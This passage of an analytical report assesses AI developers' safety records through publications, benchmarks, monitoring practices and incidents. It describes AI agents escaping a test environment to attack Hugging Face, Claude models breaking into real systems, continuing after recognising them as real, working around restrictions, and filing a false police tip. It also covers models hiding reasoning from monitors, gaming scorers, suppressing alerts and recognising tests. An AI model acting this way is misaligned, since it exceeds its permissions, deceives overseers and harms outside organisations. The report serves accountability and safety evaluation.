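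The table also includes a much broader count from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers all generative AI research, combines Google with DeepMind, and credits each company only for its share of each paper's authors.

| Papers | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research relevant to extreme risks, 2023 to May 2026 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
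| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 51 | 107 | 74 |
| All generative AI research, January 2020 to March 2025 | 62 | 969 | 64 |

Anthropic ranks first in the first row and last in the second. The conference count excludes blog posts and papers that weren't submitted to a conference, and Anthropic publishes a lot of its safety work on its own alignment blog. The count also starts in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Google DeepMind would fall far behind if the measure were safety's share of all published research, because it publishes so much research on other topics.

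The share of a developer's publications that concern safety can also be misleading. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, and Finke suggested that people judging by recent output alone might rank the two equally. A commenter pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's alignment blog. Another objected that companies keep secret most of their work on making models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's true share from publications. A company could raise safety's share of its publications by publishing less of its other research.

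Counting citations produces yet another ranking. Using a broad definition of safety that includes bias and reliability, Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI had more citations than Google DeepMind, which had written more papers. But their data lacked a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, compared with 8,127 for all the Anthropic research in the data. Adding that paper would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, provided it counts as safety research. The training method it describes made models less likely to produce harmful answers, but also much more useful to customers.

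These counts can distinguish a company that publishes dozens of safety papers from one that publishes none, but they can't show which of the top three is most serious about safety. For the first five months of 2026, the institute lists eight papers from Anthropic, seven from Google DeepMind and five from OpenAI, and a different rule for what to include could easily reverse that order. The person who shared *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* on the forum LessWrong called counting crude because it "misses how good the papers are".

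### When a safety score measures ability

Companies also cite scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, as evidence of progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether these scores measure anything beyond a model's general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability work or publicity as progress on safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same mean and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models and gave each model a single capability score.

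Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high was barely distinguishable from another capability test. They treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

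| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
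| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability and computing power. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as safety progress. For example, one part of BBQ, a test for social bias, has questions whose answers are clear from the context. BBQ's creators included them for comparison with the ambiguous questions, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The researchers found that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported improvements on that part as a safety result.

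Truthfulness and moral knowledge still matter even if benchmark scores for them rise with general capability. A customer benefits from truthful answers even if any more capable model would have given them, but a higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that the developer did any safety work. A high correlation between capability and benchmark scores across models doesn't show that a particular safety method is useless, because researchers can still apply the method to one model and measure the difference. Nor is a low correlation enough to show that a benchmark measures safety well.

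Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, not research programmes, and left out fields without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models, so their results don't show that half of safety research is a sham. Their conclusion that the theory behind much alignment research is counterproductive goes beyond their evidence. Correlations between test scores can show that a benchmark measures an idea poorly, but not that the idea is wrong.

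Later researchers found that the choice of benchmark and of models matters even more than this suggests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Three of these benchmarks produced very different rankings of the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, was the best of the 18 at not completing harmful tasks, but it had the worst result on another benchmark, where it recognised only 4% of harmless records of agents' actions as harmless.

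They also found a flaw in the main score of that second benchmark, R-Judge. The score is the F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction *p* of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so such a model scores 0.69 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

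The link with capability was also unstable. The correlation between scores on a standard knowledge test and the ability to recognise harmless records was 0.85 on the first nine models but only 0.16 on 20 models. Ren and colleagues studied 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures may not hold for current ones. Their advice to measure the correlation again for new benchmarks and training methods still makes sense.

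*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extends the comparison to 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks with the same label did not. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, since a word such as "safety" can cover several unrelated properties. But this disagreement lets a developer pick the benchmark on which its model does best. A regulator should ask why the company chose a particular benchmark, whether it chose it before seeing the results, and how the model did on the others.

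### What a finding costs its author

A better way to judge a company's honesty from its papers is to ask what it stood to lose by publishing them. Some safety methods improve the product, so a company that cared only about sales would still want to develop them. Training on human feedback, the largest category in the 2024 count, is the best example. Delaney and colleagues note that it began as a safety technique and also made models much more helpful. A paper on such a method can be excellent and make models safer, but a company indifferent to safety might well have published it too.

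The topics companies study fit this explanation. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, six universities produced more than twice as many generative AI papers as five companies. The companies almost matched the universities on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors that customers notice quickly, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. On misinformation, which mostly harms people other than customers, the companies had eight papers to the universities' 53.

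Companies may also publish findings that embarrass their competitors. These findings can be accurate and useful, and rivals have the skill and motive to look for flaws. But publishing them does the company little harm and may win it customers, so it is almost no evidence of how the company would treat bad news about itself. Outsiders can rely on the findings if they can repeat the tests, regardless of the company's motive.

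A finding that embarrasses the author's own company is more informative. Delaney and colleagues explain that a company might avoid research on misbehaving models because the research may alarm the public and encourage regulation. It may also increase the company's legal liability, because a court is more likely to find negligence if the company demonstrably knew that its product could be unsafe.

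Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and users and safety staff would like to treat that text as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, mentioned it 39% of the time.

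In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with a loophole that let them earn full marks without doing the work. The models learned to use it almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning hardly ever mentioned it. The researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal some problems but can't reliably rule them out.

The paper reflected badly on Anthropic's best model at the time, and a competitor's model had described its reasoning more faithfully. It also weakened a safety method that Anthropic might later want to cite in its own defence. A company that suppressed all unwelcome results would not have released it. But few customers choose a model for how faithfully it describes its reasoning, so Anthropic probably lost few sales. It may even have gained, because the researchers it wants to hire admire such candour. The paper is therefore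 good evidence that Anthropic's staff could publish unflattering technical results in 2025, but weaker evidence that they could have published something that seriously threatened revenue.

Publishing research on harm to paying customers would be a harder test of a developer's trustworthiness. Quill, the invented developer whose lonely users were becoming dependent on its chatbot, had the data for an important paper and a strong commercial reason not to write it. Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none from companies or universities on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some. Universities have a better excuse for the gap than companies do, because only the companies can see most of the conversations.

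### What companies leave unpublished

Some safety research should stay private. Describing how a company blocks attacks can help attackers get past its defences, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies withhold a lot of work on robustness for this reason. Other findings would help competitors build more capable models, and sometimes researchers don't have time to write a paper. An outsider therefore can't treat every gap in the record as concealment.

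Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research in general became less public between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. They offer two possible reasons. DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of a commercial product, Gemini, and it may have been withholding papers to protect its competitive position.

They support the second reason with an April 2025 Financial Times article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, which reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Current and former employees said the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had become more reluctant to release work that made Gemini look worse than competing models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in ways that preserved its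 teams' ability to publish. Finke has since written that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder than researchers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish.

A six-month embargo protects trade secrets and does little harm to most safety research. Reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is more worrying, because Google DeepMind's published research would then make its models look better than they are. The report relies on unnamed employees, and the company's reply did not settle whether they were right about Gemini.

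Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. When Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024, he wrote that limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, though he considered some limits reasonable. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left, had warned colleagues that his team risked becoming an advocacy arm of the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions because it was releasing the technology.

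Kwon's argument would justify publishing the problem along with a solution, but not withholding the problem until a solution exists. Economic research also differs from research on dangerous models, so the episode is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's safety teams.

Selective publication can make a company look more candid than it is. Suppose a developer completes 20 studies, ten with welcome results and ten with unwelcome ones, and publishes all ten welcome results but only two of the others. Readers see 12 papers, two of them critical of the company, and may admire its openness without knowing about the other eight studies. A developer that had completed only those 12 studies and published them all would have the same public record.

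Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering clinical trials before they know the results. AI developers could do something similar by telling an external evaluator about each safety study when it begins. The evaluator could then report how many remained unpublished after a year, without revealing anything that would help an attacker or a competitor.

### From research to practice

Safety research protects people only if companies use it. Monitoring of models' reasoning is a good case to check because OpenAI has published research on it, says it uses the technique, and faces criticism from people who worked on it there. In the basic method, one AI model reads the reasoning another writes while working and flags signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around a restriction.

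In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. To keep this safeguard working, a developer therefore has to be careful how it trains its models, even if less careful training would make them look better behaved.

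OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents. According to the Future of Life Institute, it uses one of its most capable reasoning models to do this. The model has access to the whole conversation, including the agents' reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intentions or break security rules. OpenAI says the monitoring covers all standard internal uses of coding agents.

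That claim is specific, but it covers only standard coding agents, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI added a new monitoring system afterwards, which suggests it no longer thought the existing arrangements were enough.

Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, Korbak and Balesni, had led a 2025 paper with co-authors from several AI companies. The paper warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models' reasoning and urged them to protect it. In their letter, the three researchers called on OpenAI to do so. Financial Express reports concerns that the design of OpenAI's latest models makes their reasoning harder to monitor.

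OpenAI's research leaders answered that monitorability had "long been a core piece of our research program". They pointed to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a set of tests they had released for others to use, and the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. They also agreed that preserving monitorability requires commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

These publications are good evidence that OpenAI understands the problem, but they don't answer the criticism. A company can study a safeguard thoroughly and still choose a model design that weakens it, especially if the design makes the model faster or more capable. A commitment that depends on the whole industry has the same weakness as a promise to pause only if everyone else does. Evaluators with access to the models' full reasoning could settle the dispute by running OpenAI's own tests on each new model and reporting whether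 it was easier or harder to monitor than the last.

The number of papers a company has published is a poor guide to which other companies monitor their models. Z.ai has no papers on the institute's list, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all internal use of its models and checks it for abnormal activity. Alibaba has four papers and no public plan for monitoring internal use. Anthropic, which has the most papers, plans to have AI search the logs of its development work for problems. It acknowledges that models will do much of the research behind its risk assessments and could undermine them if they were good at deception. Google DeepMind says it will apply safeguards, such as monitoring models' reasoning, if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. These are the companies' own accounts.

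Some of the index's reviewers doubt that this kind of research deserves its prominence, even when companies apply it. One objected to relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention" and because studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it. A reviewer also argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, involved models that were arguably too eager to please their users. Researchers who looked inside such a model for hidden goals might find nothing wrong.

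The objection is strongest against research that only identifies a problem. It applies less to a monitor that can stop an agent before it acts, and OpenAI's safety policy lists requiring human approval of an agent's actions as one possible safeguard. Prevention also depends on detection, as shown by the gap in Anthropic's safety classifier that went unnoticed for a long time. A regulator assessing a monitoring system should therefore ask how long it takes to stop a model after an alert, and whether the person on duty can stop it without first asking the executives whose project would be delayed.

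## What a model's behaviour shows about its developer

Outsiders can use a company's released models and sometimes hear about serious failures of unreleased ones, but they can't read its monitoring logs. When a model flatters a troubled user or breaks into another company's computers, many people conclude that its developer is careless or dishonest. They may be right, but the conclusion depends on several steps, any of which can go wrong.

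### From the behaviour to the company

An observer first has to establish what the model did and how often it does it. They then have to find the cause, which could be the training, the company's instructions to the model, the set-up of a test, or a user who worked hard to get a bad answer. Finally, they have to find out what the company knew beforehand and what it did afterwards.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users excessively. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) points out that this contradicted OpenAI's own behaviour specification. OpenAI withdrew the update and blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training. It later said that some of its testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. The episode is therefore better evidence about how OpenAI tested models, and how much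 it listened to its testers, than about whether it wanted a model that flattered users.

Companies rarely reveal what they knew, but it sometimes becomes public. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Future of Life Institute, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account. Altman later apologised. If the report is accurate, the way OpenAI handled its employees' warning is better evidence about the company than anything the model wrote.

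Bad behaviour often shows a lack of ability, as in Larch's case, rather than bad intent. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both careful and careless developers have models that misbehave, so one more example hardly helps to tell them apart. It is more revealing if a developer knew about a problem and told the public it was under control.

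### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks help with the first step, because every model gets the same requests. The Future of Life Institute's index uses two that Stanford University publishes. HELM Safety combines five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AIR-Bench has 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests that a model appropriately refuses. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

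The table gives the results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on 31 May 2026. There were none for Meta, and most of the other companies have released newer models since. The table also includes XSTest, one of the five parts of HELM Safety, which checks whether a model can refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar.

| Developer and model | HELM Safety | XSTest alone | AIR-Bench |
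|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Z.ai has the best score on AIR-Bench and by far the worst on XSTest. AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Some of Z.ai's high score may come from refusing too much, which would annoy a business customer without making anyone safer.

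Some of the low scores may be due to technical faults. HELM Safety includes BBQ, a test for social bias, and the institute lists Google DeepMind's score on it as 0.00. The published average of 0.87 leaves out that zero; with it, the average would be 0.70. Mistral scored 0.14 on BBQ, which is lower than the score expected from guessing at random among the three possible answers. BBQ counts only exact matches, so a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format gets no credit.

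Alibaba comes first on HELM Safety, but it got a D- in the institute's index and has published no safety framework. Both results can hold because a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests without planning for how to handle a dangerous model. The scores also measure behaviour under fairly ordinary conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned good ratings on another benchmark, AILuminate, but that every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get past its safeguards.

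### Testing models against their makers' own rules

A company has less reason to object to being judged by its own rules than by an outsider's idea of good behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against rules that AI companies had published. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 from rules that DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. GPT-4.1 generated 20 prompts for each statement, or 2,360 in all, and a judge model decided whether each of the models' answers complied with the statement.

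In Ahmed and colleagues' main comparison, each developer's model answered prompts about that developer's rules and also judged the answers. They reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of all three developers' models, so lenient self-judging probably doesn't explain the ranking.

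The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures don't mean that ordinary users see a broken rule in every fourth or fifth answer. Google's score is also based on rules for a much older chatbot, and Google had not promised that Gemini would follow them.

The judges made mistakes too. One of OpenAI's rules requires models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. Judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule as well as the judges, who applied it too literally.

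Sometimes the rules themselves conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with over 300,000 scenarios that forced 12 models to choose between values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed most. The researchers found some principles too vague to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one, and others that contradicted each other, which no amount of training could make a model obey at once.

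A detailed specification gives testers more to find fault with, so a low score can partly reflect a developer's willingness to be specific. The score is mainly evidence of the developer's ability. It becomes evidence about integrity if the developer learns that its model regularly breaks a published rule and fixes neither the model nor the text.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on two of its own models for comparison. For its own models, each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The testers used the models through developer APIs, so the results did not cover the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

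Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was concerned about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help with misuse. The first finding is more convincing, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from praising a competitor. The models are now obsolete, and the test matters mostly as a precedent for developers evaluating each other's models. However, companies that expect to test each other again may have a reason to soften their criticism.

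The next case in which one company's findings changed the other's testing was unplanned. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time, and neither had the first two organisations it reached.

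Anthropic deserves credit for looking for incidents without an outside complaint, and for publishing within ten days of OpenAI's announcement. But it had held the records of the April incident for about three months. In June, its known incidents would have been a poor basis for an outsider's judgment, because Anthropic had searched so little.

### Three incidents compared

It helps to compare what warning each company had, how it detected the problem, when it told others and what it fixed, because the worst behaviour does not always reveal the most about a developer. The table's dates for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, those for Anthropic from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), and those for xAI from the Future of Life Institute.

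| | OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic: false police tip | xAI: sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission in May 2026, and a security alert followed on 27 June | No earlier warning about this test is public | Grok had failed publicly in other ways in 2025 |
| Detection | 20 July, a week after the attack ended | 28 September, 72 days after the tip | People could see the images on X |
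| Disclosure | 21 July | To the police on 7 October and the public on 9 October | The failure was public before xAI responded on 4 January 2026 |
| Repair | Stopped the tests, shut down the main model and improved monitoring | Ended the automated test and added a check to future ones | Restricted image editing on X on 15 January, but not effectively in the separate Grok app |

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Some agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Before it knew this, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

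The earlier warnings are more damaging to OpenAI than the week's delay. After the alert on 27 June, staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and took the service offline. It resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. In its report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

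OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but mistakenly assumed that an automated scorer would check their method. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

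In its report published the same day, OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Even with more than a thousand transcripts, the two teams disagreed on the cause. This disagreement affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that already had them.

The outside investigation also left out what would help most in judging the company: the earlier warnings, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI limited it mainly to the week of the attack and to seven questions about the agents, and could redact anything that was not public. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that the investigators had not been able to run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI's own account of what it knew and how well it responded is still the most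 detailed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The state also says that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. It wants a judge to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), but no court has yet ruled on the case.

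OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to its efforts since the attack to understand and address such behaviour. METR's findings at other companies support the first point. But other companies' incidents can't excuse what OpenAI did with its own warnings in May, June and early July, which the suit also covers.

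On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on the Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

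This was largely a failure to write good instructions. However, most of the other unintended actions in Anthropic's October report were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Clearer instructions alone won't fix a model that gets around the instructions it has, so Anthropic said it was also changing Claude's training.

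The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not looking, though the nine days could also have been shorter. After the July incidents, Anthropic had searched recent tests of its pre-release models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. That search would probably have missed Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since 2025.

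In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions and promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. That July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours.

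In January 2026 users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first responded by warning that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Eleven days later it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, but journalists found that the separate Grok app still made these edits.

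Users typed those requests, but xAI decided what its product would produce for them. The cause is easier to trace than in the other two incidents, because the company was offering an image tool to the public rather than testing an unreleased model. The slow and incomplete repair is worse evidence about xAI than the first failure, because the problem was known by then. The three Grok failures had different causes, but together they suggest that xAI's promised monitoring was not catching problems before the public did.

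### Why a count of failures can punish candour

Ranking developers by their number of known incidents can be misleading, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more failures, and one that publishes what it finds will have a longer list.

Two hypothetical developers, Finch and Osprey, publish every case of serious misbehaviour that their monitoring catches. Finch's models misbehave 40 times in a year and its monitoring catches 90% of the cases, so it publishes 36. Osprey's models misbehave 200 times, but its monitoring catches only 5%, so it publishes 10. Finch looks more than three times as bad as Osprey, although it had a fifth as many failures. The next year, Osprey halves its failures to 100 and its monitoring catches 40% of them. It publishes 40, and newspapers report that its incidents have quadrupled.

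Real counts depend just as much on the method. The AI Incident Database, whose editors check each report by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically collects news reports in many languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. At Anthropic, a much wider search of 481 million transcripts raised the number of known break-ins during tests from three to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Finding the fourth doesn't show whether the models had become more dangerous since July.

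The suit against OpenAI shows that a company that counts its own incidents risks having the count used against it, which other developers' lawyers have probably noticed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

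OpenAI may not have volunteered the figure of 80, since Bonta's office had subpoenaed it in October. And a state can hardly ignore 80 losses of control because the company was honest about them. But if a court treats each disclosed incident as a violation and has no way to penalise a company for failing to look for incidents, a developer can best limit its penalties by keeping poor records. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, were aware of a similar risk. They wrote that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this possibility affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

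It would help if developers published the size of their search along with the number of failures they found. An external evaluator could also estimate how much a developer misses by staging harmless incidents. If the evaluator staged 100 at Osprey in the first year and Osprey noticed five, the ten real incidents it reported would suggest a true total of about 200. Real failures are probably harder to notice than staged ones, so the estimate would be a minimum, but it would still be much fairer to Finch than the raw count.

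### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will behave worse in ordinary use than it did in the test. The problem can grow even if scores stay the same, because more capable models tend to be better at noticing when they are being tested.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see it misbehave 5% of the time. The next version recognises 80% of its tests but misbehaves in 25% of the rest. Testers again see it misbehave 5% of the time and might report that nothing has changed, although the new model is two and a half times as likely to misbehave in ordinary use.

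OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 raise this concern. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

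The system card's finding about test recognition makes the model's good scores less reassuring than similar scores would have been for the earlier model. The scores may still be accurate, since a model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else. OpenAI's decision to publish the finding counts in its favour, because customers couldn't have learned this by comparing the two models' scores.

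Models also mistake real situations for tests. In the three incidents Anthropic found in July, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the first mistake, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on anyway.

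Records of ordinary use are less vulnerable to this problem than staged tests, because most of the work in them is real. But only the company holds them, and they are far too large for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI to analyse their transcripts, and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those evaluated. It helped the investigators that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

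### Why good behaviour may not last

A developer whose current models behave well may not yet have built one that is difficult to control. OpenAI's test environment had contained weaker models adequately, and according to the company's report, the environment's restrictions reflected how it understood the threat at the time. Then its models learned to find flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them. The earlier lack of incidents had depended on the models' limitations, so it was not proof of good containment.

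Anthropic saw a more hopeful trend in its three July incidents. The oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. But Anthropic cautioned that three unplanned incidents are not an experiment, and that even the newest model went further than it should have before stopping. In November, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. If so, a developer has to improve its supervision with each more capable model to maintain the same level of safety.

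A company's strongest model is also far more expensive to withdraw than an update that makes a chatbot flatter users. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July, but that model was a research prototype it had never intended to sell. Its customers could still use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

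## Combining the evidence into a judgement

A job applicant who has read an AI developer's policies, papers and incident reports may have a dozen pieces of conflicting evidence to weigh before deciding whether to accept its offer. She can combine them into one overall grade, as a scorecard does, or use them to answer several questions separately.

### One grade or several answers

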